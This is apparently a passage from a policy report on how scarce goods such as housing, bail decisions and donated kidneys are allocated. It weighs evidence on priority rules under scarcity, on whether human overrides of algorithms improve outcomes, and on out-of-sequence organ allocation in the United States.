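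The loss from a guarantee also changes with supply, as the food-bank researchers found in their model. If the aircraft had 120 places, the city would fill 100 and the valley would get the other 20 anyway, so a guarantee of 20 would change nothing. With 100 places, the guarantee reduces the number of people served by 800, or 8%. With 50 places, the reduction is still 800, but the aircraft could serve at most 5,000, so the loss is 16%. Had the minister guaranteed the valley 20% of the places instead, it would get 10 of the 50 and the loss would stay at 8%. A fixed number therefore protects the valley from a shortage that a percentage would make it share with the city. The two rules give the same result on a 100-place aircraft, so a minister could easily approve one without noticing the difference.

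Some politicians may not want to see these figures, because vagueness can help people with different priorities agree. But the airlift leaves fewer pallets for the valley whether or not anyone calculates how many.

### When places run short

*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, by Erina Seh-Young Moon and Shion Guha, examines how scarcity affects two simple priority rules. Under hierarchical prioritisation, an agency serves categories of people in order until the places run out. If they run out partway through a category, everyone in it has an equal chance of getting one of the remaining places. Under weighted prioritisation, each category gets a fixed share of the places, so these "weights" resemble the minister's 20% guarantee more than the weight that tipped the airlift plan.

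If a category of *n* people gets a share *s* of *B* places, each person's chance under the weighted rule is *sB*/*n*, up to a maximum of 1. In a hypothetical example, 40 older people and 80 younger people compete for 60 places. If older people come first, all 40 get a place and each younger person has a 25% chance. If each group gets half the places, each older person has a 75% chance and each younger person has a 37.5% chance.

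If ten more older people apply under the strict order, they all get in, and each younger person's chance falls from 25% to 12.5%. Moon and Guha call this a tension between categories. It runs in one direction, because extra younger applicants would never affect the older ones. Under fixed shares, the ten new applicants compete only with other older people, whose chances fall from 75% to 60%, while younger people's chances stay the same. The tension is then within the category, and it exists in every category that has too few places.

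The two rules differ more when places are scarcer. Suppose only 30 places are available for the original 120 people. Under the strict order, older people have a 75% chance and younger people have none. Under fixed shares, older people's chance halves to 37.5% and younger people's to about 19%, so an older person is still twice as likely to get a place as a younger one.

Moon and Guha mainly studied groups that neither rule mentions. They used October 2024 shelter figures from a large North American city to model a policy that favours families over single adults, and compared the results for refugee claimants and everyone else. With enough housing for 5% of the shelter population, or 468 people, the policy would house 5.5% of refugee claimants and 4.4% of others. It doesn't mention refugee claimants, but a larger proportion of them are in families.

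The gap is about one percentage point, which a minister might think negligible, but in relative terms a refugee claimant is 26% more likely to get housing. The relative figure is closer to how the policy would look to someone waiting for a place. When the researchers gave families 70% of the places and single adults 30%, the relative gap fell to 13%.

The two measures also change differently as the budget grows. Under the families-first rule, the relative gap stays at its highest until every family has housing, then closes as single adults get places. The gap in percentage points starts near zero and grows as more families move in. An official who watched only percentage points would therefore be least worried when housing was scarcest.

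In theory, the relative gap can become enormous. Moon and Guha give the example of one group with a 40% chance of getting help and another with a 1% chance. If each gains one percentage point, the difference stays at 39 points, but the first group goes from 40 times as likely to get help to about 20 times as likely. They call such disparities "explosive". The gap in their housing example is much smaller, and it doesn't change while only families are getting places.

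The improvement from 26% to 13% also depends on the 70–30 split, which Moon and Guha chose arbitrarily. Shares proportional to each category's size would remove the gap between refugees and others, but only because everyone would have the same chance, as in a lottery. Their model doesn't measure how much anyone needs or would gain from housing, so it can't show whether favouring families is worth the disparity. It also leaves places unused once a category is full, which a real agency could avoid with a fallback like the one in the vaccine plan.

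Politicians should ask how a rule would work in a year of severe shortage before approving it. "Families first" may seem mild when there is housing for half the people in shelters, but when there is housing for only 5%, a single adult has no chance of getting a place.

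## Do human overrides improve the allocation?

Once someone has set the algorithm's goal, an agency still has to decide whether its staff may override the results. Overrides help if enough of them are right to outweigh the harm from the wrong ones, and only data can show how many are right. The clearest measurements come from companies and criminal courts, where an exception for one person rarely takes anything from another.

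### Two comparisons

A study can compare officials who use an algorithm with officials who don't, or with the algorithm alone. Only the second comparison tests whether overrides help. Suppose caseworkers make the right choice 60% of the time on their own and 70% of the time with an algorithm's advice, while the algorithm alone is right 75% of the time. The first comparison shows a gain of 10 percentage points, but the second shows that the caseworkers' overrides reduce accuracy by 5 points.

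In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from experiments of both kinds. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. *Humanwashing* (2026), which criticises loose claims about human oversight, notes that in these results, combining the two lowered performance where the AI was better than people and raised it where the AI was not.

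Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their 2024 work in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This estimate is larger than the 0.23 found in 2024, but its margin of error runs from 0.18 to 0.52, so the gap may not have grown.

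Combinations of people and AI did better when the two handled different parts of a task. This is consistent with the case for deferral, but the finding is exploratory and the experiments differed in many other ways. The update excludes rule-based aids and simple predictive models, so it provides no evidence about points formulas. Studies of particular workplaces are more informative about allocation than either average.

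### Car parts and cardboard boxes

At a car-parts retailer, a data-driven tool flagged products for removal from particular stores, and merchants could overrule it. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested how these overrides affected profitability. For each of about 4,400 products, a random 15% of the stores followed the tool and the rest followed the merchants' decisions. Overall, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

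However, the merchants' overrides raised profits on products in the growth stage, when sales are still building, and lowered them on mature and declining products. The growth-stage result held when the researchers varied the assumed cost of holding unsold stock. A likely reason is that the tool had less sales history for newer products. A merchant might know that a popular car is reaching the age when its alternators fail, before this shows up in the sales figures. A relief agency might see the same pattern with a newly opened clinic, where a few months of records are a poor guide to future needs.

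Warehouse workers depart from algorithms for other reasons. At Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, software tells packers which items to put in which box and in what order. Sun and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that the departures increased packing time. They distinguish two causes. In an "information deviation", the packer finds a better solution by using knowledge the software lacks, perhaps that a coat folds flatter than its listed size suggests. In a "complexity deviation", the packer can't or won't follow the instruction exactly, perhaps because nine awkward items fit only in one fiddly arrangement.

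The researchers then built an algorithm that predicts when a packer is likely to switch to a larger box and changes the instruction beforehand. They randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. For the packages it targeted, the new algorithm cut switching from 29.5% to 23.8% and average packing time by 4.5%.

This trial didn't block any overrides, so it can't show what effect the packers' discretion had. It does show that some overrides happen because instructions are hard to follow. If drivers keep splitting a relief load because the plan allows 20 minutes to empty a lorry that takes 40, the agency should correct the plan. But anticipating overrides can be risky in public services. If caseworkers tend to turn away people with criminal records, software that learned this habit would stop proposing them, and the overrides that revealed the habit would disappear.

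Prediction can also save staff time. *Targeted Automation and Sustaining Human-AI Learning* (Imdahl, Schmidt and Hoberg, 2025) proposes predicting whether a planner will adjust a recommendation, because adjustments to a well-tuned system can be rare and may even make its recommendations worse. In Imdahl's slides on the same research, planners adjusted 3.5% of recommendations. An agency could automate many of the recommendations that staff would leave unchanged. But a prediction that a planner will change a recommendation does not show that the change will improve it.

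### Screening overrides at Zalando

Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, has tried to predict which overrides are improvements. Its algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country. Category managers can replace these discounts with a single deeper one for all countries. The managers know about fashion trends that the algorithm can't detect, but the algorithm can adjust for differences between countries.

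*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments at a company whose managers could override its pricing algorithm. In the first, the researchers used the company's forecasts to compare the profit margin at each manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's price. They then took the half of the overrides with the worst predicted results, covering about 33,000 products in 12 countries, and blocked a random selection for 15 days without the managers' knowledge. Blocking these overrides raised prices by about 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but raised profit by 237%. The profit increase is so large partly because the products would otherwise have earned little.

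The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and blocked overrides regardless of their predicted quality. Revenue fell by 38% on the products managers had tried to reprice, and profit on those products fell by 13%, though the fall in profit was not statistically significant. Across the whole range, most of which had no overrides, neither revenue nor profit changed significantly.

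The near-zero average combined results from two groups of overrides. Blocking those with above-median predictions cut profit on the affected products by 32%. Blocking the others raised profit by about 10%, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The second experiment therefore gives good evidence that the better-ranked overrides were valuable, but only weak support for the first experiment's finding that the worse-ranked ones did harm.

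Screening overrides by predicted quality can gain more than allowing or blocking them all. Suppose officials request 200 overrides, of which 100 would gain 6 points each and 100 would lose 4 each. Allowing all of them gains 200 points, blocking all of them gains nothing, and a perfect screen would gain 600. A real screen would be imperfect, but one that let through 80 of the good overrides and 20 of the bad ones would still gain 400, twice as much as allowing them all.

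When a manager disagrees with the algorithm, Zalando's screen evaluates the disagreement using the algorithm's own forecasts. That can work if people's usual mistake shows up in the forecasts, such as offering the same discount in countries with very different demand. It would fail for the waterworks generator in the airlift example. The system has no figure for the people the generator would serve, so the screen would count 500 people losing their supplies and nobody gaining.

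An agency would do better to build its screen from the results of past overrides. It might find, for example, that requests turn out well when the dispatcher has phoned someone at the site and badly when she has only read an email. It should also let through a few randomly chosen low-ranked requests to learn how the blocked ones would have turned out.

### Judges and the outcomes nobody sees

Bail research has made the most progress on this problem of missing outcomes. In a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, a points formula recommended whether to release defendants before trial, and judges could overrule it for any reason. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided there between 2016 and 2020. The judges overruled 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations.

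A judge may overrule the formula because she is more lenient than its designers or disagrees about who is dangerous. To isolate the second reason, the researchers compared each judge with the formula at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked how the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have behaved.

But the judge had detained some of those 80, so nobody could know whether they would have missed court or been arrested again if released. Simple assumptions don't help, because the share of judges who did worse than the formula could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether we assume that every detained defendant would have behaved well or that every one would have behaved badly.

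The researchers' solution depends on the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random. Judges therefore saw similar groups of defendants, but they released different proportions of them. Suppose that, among defendants at or below a certain risk score, judges who released 80% saw misconduct from 12% of those they released, and judges who released 90% saw misconduct from 13%. Extending the line to 100% suggests that 14% would have misbehaved if judges had released the whole group. With its cut-off at that score, the formula would have released exactly this group, so its estimated misconduct rate is also 14%. Repeating the calculation at other cut-offs gives an estimate of the formula's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

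The method assumes that the trend continues up to a release rate of 100%. This requires little extrapolation because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. As a check, the researchers extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and made extreme assumptions about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the formula.

In the main estimate, 90% of judges did worse than the formula when they overrode it, and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random, although the margin of error is almost 28 points either way.

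The researchers add that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate from 15.9% to 14.7%. But more defendants would have misbehaved. The judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 13 of those misbehaved. If they had released all 100, nearly 15 would have.

The better judges overrode the formula about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of information outside the formula. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points, according to a chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial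 Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

Limiting overrides to the best 10% of judges would be difficult because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably, and years of experience didn't predict who did well. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but that is a poor basis for deciding whether any one judge may override.

By contrast, another bail study, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that replacing judges with a risk score or a large language model would have made cash bail decisions less accurate. In its randomised trial, judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases and not in others, and the recommendations didn't make their decisions more accurate. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judging, describes a comparison in which a risk tool gave more false alarms than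 judges working alone, which suggests that the tool was needlessly harsh.

These results can all be true. Angelova and her co-authors compare the formula and the judge at the same release rate, so a harsh cut-off doesn't count against the formula. Their comparison tests how well the algorithm ranks people. The trial counted needless harshness as an error, so it also tested where someone had set the cut-off. If an agency has ten beds, the number of beds sets the cut-off, so the ranking matters more.

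### Ordering stock with a language model

A recent logistics experiment offers more encouraging evidence about human judgment. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 people in a classroom manage a shop's stock of three products, one at a time, by choosing how much to order each period. A standard formula suggested an order, and in some rounds a language model revised the suggestion and explained its reasoning. The scores measure profit on a common scale, where higher is better.

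| Who decided | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model, using the formula | 0.482 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Person, advised by the formula and the language model | 0.534 |
| Language model, with general guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

People who made the final decision with advice from both the formula and the language model scored about 10% higher than the best alternative. One reason was that they wrote off orders that never arrived and ordered more. The formula kept counting those orders as stock on its way, and the language model didn't always detect the loss. In summer, participants also ordered fewer blazers than the language model advised, and they ordered more as autumn approached.

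Giving the language model general guidance did no better than leaving it alone. In this game at least, people helped more by correcting particular orders than by giving broad instructions. This is little evidence on whether a minister should set priorities between groups, because everyone in the game had the same goal, profit.

The experiment had only three products, and the average benefit to an individual participant was clear for just one. Stronger models may also detect more lost orders without help. Still, the result shows that a person and an AI together can outperform either alone when the person regularly notices things the AI misses.

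### What carries over to a fixed stock

Zalando can discount one coat without denying anyone another coat. The discount may still draw customers away from similar coats. To limit this effect, the researchers kept close substitutes in the same arm of each experiment. On a full aircraft, every override displaces other pallets, so a study also has to measure the effect on them.

Bail looks even less like allocation, because a judge can release one defendant without detaining another. But the comparison at equal release rates holds the number of releases fixed, so within it a judge who releases someone the formula would detain must also detain someone it would release. The finding that most judges made these swaps badly is therefore a warning for officials who reorder a waiting list.

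A bail judge, though, succeeds if the people she releases behave well, while a housing agency should care how much difference a place makes to each household that might get it. Suppose an algorithm offers the last supported flat to the Evanses, but a caseworker gives it to the Davises instead. The table shows each household's chance of still having a home in six months.

| Household | With the flat | Without it | Gain |
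|---|---|---|---|
| Davises | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Evanses | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

The caseworker gave up a gain of 40 points for a gain of 10, but she would look wise if the agency followed up only the households it had housed, because the Davises' 90% is better than the Evanses' 60%. Bail researchers lacked one outcome for each detained defendant, which was how that person would have behaved if released. The agency lacks two for every override. In this case, it doesn't know how the Evanses would have done with the flat or how the Davises would have done without it. It may not even know what happened to the Evanses after it turned them away.

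Bail judges have one legal aim, to release most people while limiting misconduct. Angelova and colleagues warn that their method is harder to use when decision-makers may pursue several aims, as in college admissions. Shelters, clinics and relief agencies usually have several aims too, so an override that lowers the number of people served may reflect a different view of fairness rather than a mistake.

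The judges had less chance to learn anything new than most caseworkers do. They generally decided before the hearing, based on a written report. The hearing itself lasted less than five minutes, and they usually asked the defendant no questions. A caseworker who spends an hour with a family may find out much more, so the 90% figure could be too pessimistic for her. But she may also grow attached to that family and overlook others she hasn't met.

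Hiring is a closer comparison because each post can go to only one candidate. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that managers who more often overrode recommendations made worse hires. That agrees with the bail result, but a company tries to hire the most productive worker, not the person who needs the job most.

The percentages from shops and courts can't predict how overrides would affect a shelter or an airlift. The evidence on why overrides succeed or fail transfers better to those settings.

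### When overrides help

The successful overrides mostly relied on a specific fact or local knowledge that the algorithm lacked. The students noticed that an order had gone missing, and the better judges considered a defendant's mental health. The merchants did well on products with a short sales history. The St. Louis caseworkers also seem to have known things that simple rules left out.

Overrides did badly when people applied the same answer to very different places or let one alarming case affect their decision on the next. Seniority does not guarantee that an official will avoid either mistake. A low override rate does not guarantee it either, since the weaker judges overrode about as often as the better ones.

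The size of an override may help predict whether it improves the allocation. Baek and colleagues cite a 2009 study of four supply-chain companies in which small manual adjustments to forecasts tended to make them less accurate, while large ones tended to improve them. Perhaps people make small adjustments out of habit and large ones only when they have a reason. A dispatcher is probably wasting her time if she trims two pallets because the city's figure feels high, but probably not if she removes five because the waterworks has just reported a failed pump.

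An agency could therefore ask officials to support each override with a fact that someone else can check, and give them more freedom where records are sparse or conditions have just changed. Some of the officials' advantage over the algorithm is temporary, because the agency can add the missing facts to its data.

### A trial for a public agency

None of these studies randomly blocked overrides in a public system with a fixed stock and then followed up everyone affected. The Sierra Leone trial came close, but pharmacists could change the allocations under both the old and new systems, so it can't show whether their changes helped.

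A housing agency could test whether overrides improve the allocation by randomising them. A caseworker who wanted to depart from the algorithm would enter her request and her reason, and the system would identify the household that would lose its place. The system would then carry out or block the override with equal probability. Six months later, the agency would check on both households, whichever had been housed.

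Suppose the agency received many requests like the one for the Davises. For every 100 overrides it carried out, it would expect 90 of the favoured households and 20 of the displaced ones to still be in a home, or 110 in all. For every 100 it blocked, it would expect 80 of the households the override would have favoured and 60 of those it would have displaced, or 140 in all. By comparing the two totals, the agency would find that every 100 overrides left 30 fewer households in a home, even though nobody could observe the same household both with and without a flat.

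The trial would need only about 175 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large. Detecting a difference of 10 homes per 100 would take nearly 1,600 requests, which might require several agencies to work together for a year or more.

Randomising single requests would miss how the rule itself changes caseworkers' behaviour. If they knew that a computer would block half of their overrides, they might stop making the phone calls that lead to good ones. The agency should therefore also assign different rules at random to whole offices, or to alternate months within each office. One rule would be to follow the algorithm except in emergencies, another to allow any override, and a third to screen overrides by predicted quality. A further group could decide without the algorithm, to show whether it helps. The agency would compare results for everyone who applied, including people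 who never reached the top of the list.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) is a partial precedent. It describes the first real-world randomised trial of giving judges algorithmic risk scores, in which a judge saw the scores only in randomly selected cases. But randomly withholding advice is easier to defend than randomly blocking a decision. A trial that blocked exceptions would have to exempt anyone in immediate danger, so its results wouldn't cover those cases. In England, randomly blocking an exception might also break the rule in *British Oxygen* that a body with discretion must be willing to listen. Medicine deliveries may be a better place to start, because the next delivery can correct a shortage.

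Before the trial, whoever sets the agency's goals should choose which outcomes count. The agency should report results separately for each reason officials give for their overrides. If overrides based on facts the algorithm lacked lower the total, officials are probably misjudging those facts. If overrides based on disagreement with the goal lower it, the officials may have intended that. The trial can show by how many homes those overrides lower the total, and the people who set the goal can decide whether that is too many.

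## Who receives the exceptions?

A housing agency could prove that its overrides keep more people housed and still find that most of the overrides went to households that knew a caseworker. A trial that counted only how many people stayed housed would miss this. To see who gets exceptions, researchers need a record of the order the algorithm proposed and of who received each place. The American organ transplant system keeps such a record for every donor, although parts of it are unreliable.

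### Why staff leave the list

When someone in the United States dies and becomes an organ donor, a computer produces a match run, a ranked list of the patients who could receive each organ. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the ranking rules. For kidneys, the order depends mainly on waiting time, with adjustments for children, distance, and patients whose immune systems would reject most kidneys (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026, *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*). About 90,000 people are waiting for a kidney.

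A regional body called an organ procurement organisation recovers the organs and works down the list. It offers the kidney to the first patient's transplant centre, which accepts or declines on the patient's behalf. If the centre declines, the organisation offers the kidney to the next patient's centre. Each refusal takes time, and a kidney on ice deteriorates. In August 2025, a member of OPTN's kidney committee told colleagues that the chance of placing a kidney drops steeply after six hours in the cold, according to minutes from OPTN (2025). By that month, the average gap between the first and last electronic offer of a kidney was almost 20 hours.

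Suppose a 68-year-old donor's kidney has been on ice for nine hours and the centres of the first 40 patients have declined it. The coordinator can continue down the list, or she can phone a surgeon 300 miles away who often accepts such kidneys and let that surgeon pick a patient. The second option is called allocation out of sequence. The surgeon's centre can give the kidney to any of its suitable patients, whatever their rank, and the centres the coordinator skipped may never learn it was available.

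The coordinator can't observe whether anyone further down the list would have accepted the kidney in time. If nobody would have, the kidney would have gone to waste and the exception displaces no one. If the patient ranked 45th would have taken it, that patient has lost a transplant. On the full aircraft, by contrast, the generator was certain to displace five pallets.

AOPO, the association of organ procurement organisations, calls the practice "rescue pathway allocation" and defends it as a carefully considered way to keep organs from going unused. *Fixing a Mismatch*, an article about matching kidneys to patients by age, also supports the practice when staff use it properly. The article's proposal to give nearby older patients priority for older kidneys would make many of these exceptions unnecessary.

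Procurement organisations also have a reason to skip the list. Federal regulators judge them by how many donors they find and how many organs end up in patients, and can shut down those that fall too far behind, as Glasgow (2025) reports in *Designing a Better Allocation System for 'Out of Sequence' Deceased Donor Organs*. An organisation's figures suffer when a kidney goes unused, but not when it skips a patient. In 2021, OPTN changed its distribution rules to put less emphasis on how near a patient is to the donor, which sent more kidneys around the country.

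### From rare to routine

Glasgow reports that exceptions rose from 2.2% of deceased-donor kidney transplants in 2020 to 15.7% in 2023. Yu and colleagues' counts total 328 exceptions for 2020 and 4,595 for 2024, or 22.6% of deceased-donor kidney transplants in 2024.

The share for all organs together is somewhat lower. In *AOOS Workgroup Update*, Wilkerson (2025), chair of the OPTN working group on the problem, puts it at about 1% in 2019 and about 18% in 2024.

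Any count of exceptions depends on what staff record. For each patient they skip, they enter a code for the reason, and one of the codes is "other, specify". *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition* identified 430 kidney transplants in 2023 in which staff had used a code of this kind and typed a note that clearly described an out-of-sequence placement. These made up 12% of the year's out-of-sequence kidney transplants, and five organisations accounted for 66% of them. The kidneys were, if anything, slightly better than those with the proper code, so the miscoding wasn't confined to attempts to place the worst organs.

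### Two kidneys from one donor

If exceptions mostly involve poor kidneys, comparing them with ordinary transplants reveals little about how staff use their discretion. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by studying donors who gave two kidneys. They found 4,313 donors between 2020 and 2024 who had one kidney placed in sequence and the other out of sequence through the same match run.

The researchers classified a kidney as out of sequence if a code for skipping patients appeared above its recipient on the list. If the first such code appeared at number 100, and one kidney went to the patient ranked 30th and the other to the patient ranked 150th, only the second kidney counted as out of sequence.

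| | Kidney placed in sequence | Kidney placed out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's median place on the list | 9 | 462 |
| Recipients with private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Transplants before the patient needed dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median years on dialysis, for the others | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Recipients with a college degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Black recipients | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Median distance travelled, in nautical miles | 121.8 | 163.7 |
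| Median time in the cold, in hours | 19.4 | 24.1 |

Staff also began skipping patients much earlier on the list. For the second kidney, the median point at which they did so moved from number 393 in 2020 to number 28 in 2024. The number of centres that received an offer before that point fell less, from 14 to 10, because one centre may have many patients on the list. The practice also spread, from 15 procurement organisations in 2020 to all 56 in 2024.

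In 2024, only 14.8% of these second kidneys went to the centre that had just accepted the first, although a coordinator worried about the second kidney might be expected to call that centre. Some of this may be justified, because a centre that has taken one risky kidney from a donor may not want the other. But the reasons for the early refusals don't fit well with the organ being bad. When staff left the list before number 100, centres had cited problems with the patient, such as medical unsuitability, more often, and problems with the donor less often, than when staff left it later.

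Recipients of the two kidneys did about equally well. After adjustment for age, diabetes, insurance and other characteristics, out-of-sequence recipients had an estimated 16% lower death rate (margin of error from 30% lower to 2% higher) and a 13% lower rate of failure of the transplanted kidney (from 30% lower to 8% higher). Neither difference is statistically significant. There is therefore no sign that the exceptions harmed the people who got them, and no clear sign that letting centres choose the patient made the kidneys last longer.

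### What the pairs leave open

Pairing removes most differences in quality, since the donor's age, illnesses and cause of death are the same for both kidneys, but the kidneys themselves can still differ. Of those placed out of sequence, 57.7% were right kidneys, which surgeons often find harder to transplant because the vein is shorter. One kidney may also have a damaged artery or a cyst, and the national data don't record such things.

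The order of the list weakens the comparison of recipients. The in-sequence kidneys typically went to someone near the top, and people reach the top largely by waiting, so these recipients were almost bound to have spent longer on dialysis than someone ranked 462nd. It would be fairer to compare the people who got the second kidney with the patients who had the best claim to it, those just below the point where staff began skipping. These two groups might differ less.

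The insurance gap has the same problem, because patients with good insurance may join the list earlier in their illness. The study shows that exceptions moved kidneys towards people who were better off than those at the top of the list, but it can't show that anyone chose them for that reason. Coordinators usually choose a centre, and the centre then chooses the patient, so a gap could arise at either step.

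In the research letter that Glasgow describes, which covered 2020 to 2023, recipients of out-of-sequence kidneys were also more likely to be older, male and privately insured, and to have had no dialysis. But they were more likely to be of a race other than white, whereas Yu and colleagues found more white and Asian recipients and fewer Black ones. The findings on insurance and dialysis are therefore firmer than the finding on race.

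In an interview, *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, Yu (2026) suggested that established relationships may play a part. Some procurement organisations and centres deal with each other often, even when they aren't close together. Such a relationship can be sensible if a centre's surgeon answers at three in the morning and rarely changes her mind, but it also means that a patient's chance of a kidney depends on whom their surgeon knows.

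None of this shows what happened to the people whom staff skipped. Gupta, Huang and Martin (2026), in *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions*, offer some evidence from a different kind of exception, in which a transplant centre passes over its own higher-ranked patients. They studied 27,793 transplants from 2015 to 2018 and classed a placement as deliberate if the centre turned down at least four higher-ranked patients at the same time, either when it accepted the kidney for a lower-ranked patient or afterwards.

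The favoured patients got a transplant after 2.20 years on average, compared with 2.64 for other recipients. Skipped patients waited 1.64 years for their first offer, about three months longer than the 1.37 years others waited. A centre might justify an exception if the kidney suited the favoured patient unusually well, but Gupta and colleagues found no significant overall gain in the recipients' survival. Skipping may not explain all of the difference in waiting, because the patients centres tend to skip may be ones who would have waited longer anyway.

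### Whether the exceptions save organs

Yu and colleagues studied only transplanted kidneys, so their results leave out the unused organs that exceptions are supposed to rescue. The share of recovered kidneys that went unused rose from under 20% in 2019 to around 28% in 2025, according to the kidney committee's minutes. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, a public explanation of the issue, answers the rescue argument by pointing out that non-use rose as exceptions did.

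That argument is weak by itself, because procurement organisations under pressure to find more donors recover more kidneys from older and sicker people, and those kidneys are harder to place. This would raise both non-use and the number of exceptions. Without the exceptions, even more kidneys might have gone unused.

Henson, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024* that exceptions for livers rose from 5% to 18% over those years. Rates at individual procurement organisations ranged from 2% to 39%. Organisations that made more exceptions didn't have a higher donor yield, meaning that they didn't get more use out of their donors. If skipping the list rescued many livers from going unused, those organisations would probably have had higher yields.

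Still, an organisation with unusually difficult livers might make more exceptions for that reason, and without them its yield might fall below average. The study adjusted its measures of organ use, but such adjustments rarely capture everything a surgeon looks at. Centres that took more out-of-sequence livers also accepted more offers in general. This fits the idea that coordinators call the centres most likely to accept, but it doesn't show that those livers would otherwise have gone unused.

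The kidney committee's figures suggest that many exceptions weren't rescues of hard-to-place kidneys. The committee found that 48% of the out-of-sequence kidney transplants in 2024 would have met its proposed definition of "hard to place", compared with 33% of all kidney transplants that year.

### The federal response

On 21 February 2025, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, issued a directive that dealt partly with who may make an exception (HRSA, 2025). A federal rule on wastage lets a transplant centre give an organ to another suitable patient if the intended recipient cannot use it. HRSA holds that only transplant centres have this power, not procurement organisations, and that a centre may use it only for an individual organ that would otherwise go to waste. On that reading, the rule never covered the coordinator's phone call.

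The directive also raised the possibility of favouritism. Members of an OPTN committee had been concerned about how many organs one procurement organisation sent out of sequence to a local centre that had business ties to the organisation's chief executive. HRSA ordered an audit of the "other, specify" codes and told OPTN to define what counts as an offer, which its policies had never done. Staff had been offering organs by text message and on personal mobile phones, so nobody could check the offers later.

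In its March reply, the OPTN argued that the directive's tasks would not solve the whole problem. Its operations committee described the exceptions as an attempt to reduce waste in a system that couldn't cope with increasingly complex donors, while other federal rules pushed organisations to pursue those donors.

The government launched a public dashboard on 27 August 2025. It showed that 15.2% of allocations across six types of organ were out of sequence in June 2025, compared with 19% in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. OPTN has since replaced its monthly review of individual allocations with the dashboard and compliance reports on each organisation. OPTN's *Notice of Change in Monthly Routine Allocation Review* explains that the reviews hadn't led to meaningful action. A dashboard is good at showing that an organisation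 skips far more patients than its neighbours, but it is less useful to a patient who wants to know why she was skipped.

Both tools need accurate records, and in December HRSA found reason to doubt them. A procurement organisation in the Midwest had reported that when a centre accepted a kidney for one patient and then gave it to another, staff typically went back and changed the first patient's "yes" to a "no". HRSA (2025) told OPTN in a letter that it had found other unexplained changes in the raw data, including refusals that later became acceptances. The final record doesn't show these changes because it keeps only the latest answer.

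A patient whose centre had accepted a kidney could therefore appear in the national data as having refused it. This is worse than a missing entry because it suggests that the patient was willing to be passed over. Yu and colleagues warn that they may have undercounted exceptions because some centres have to enter refusals for patients they passed over.

### The expedited pathway

Most people involved agree that there should be a quick route for difficult kidneys. The kidney committee's plan would set the conditions in advance. Under the version in its 2025 minutes, a kidney would qualify if the donor had at least two listed clinical traits or if the kidney had been cold for six hours. In 2023, 64% of donors with two or more of these traits had kidneys that went unused, compared with 28% overall.

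Software would then skip patients whose centres were unlikely to accept such a kidney, based on each centre's past decisions instead of a coordinator's "hot list" of surgeons to call. The committee expected these filters, together with the ordinary ones, to remove 59% of offers. Children, urgent cases and especially hard-to-match patients would be exempt by default, according to the May minutes from OPTN (2025).

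HRSA objected that the criteria were too broad and that nobody could audit the cold time of an offer made by phone. One surgeon on the committee worried instead that requiring an electronic notice for every offer could waste kidneys. He said that 70% to 80% of his programme's kidney transplants came from open offers, in which the centre chooses the patient, and that he sometimes accepted a kidney over the phone that his own coordinators had rejected on screen. He thought that at some point using the organ should matter more than equity, and that the committee would have to decide where that point was.

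That is a choice about goals, which coordinators have been making for themselves at number 28 or number 393. In a July memo, HRSA (2025) had already defined fairness as following the match sequence. The pathway could avoid some of the conflict. In a version that the board discussed in January, according to OPTN (2026), several centres would consider a difficult kidney at the same time, and it would go to the highest-ranked patient whose centre accepted. This would keep the queue in order and save the hours lost to asking one centre after another.

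Progress has been slow. In April, OPTN (2026) reported that exceptions had fallen since 2025 and that the working group had written criteria for the kidney pathway, but that several parts of the group's work were still in development or on hold. The August board agenda from OPTN (2026) listed a discussion of the new definition of an offer, ahead of a vote to put it out for public comment in September, but had no item on the kidney pathway.

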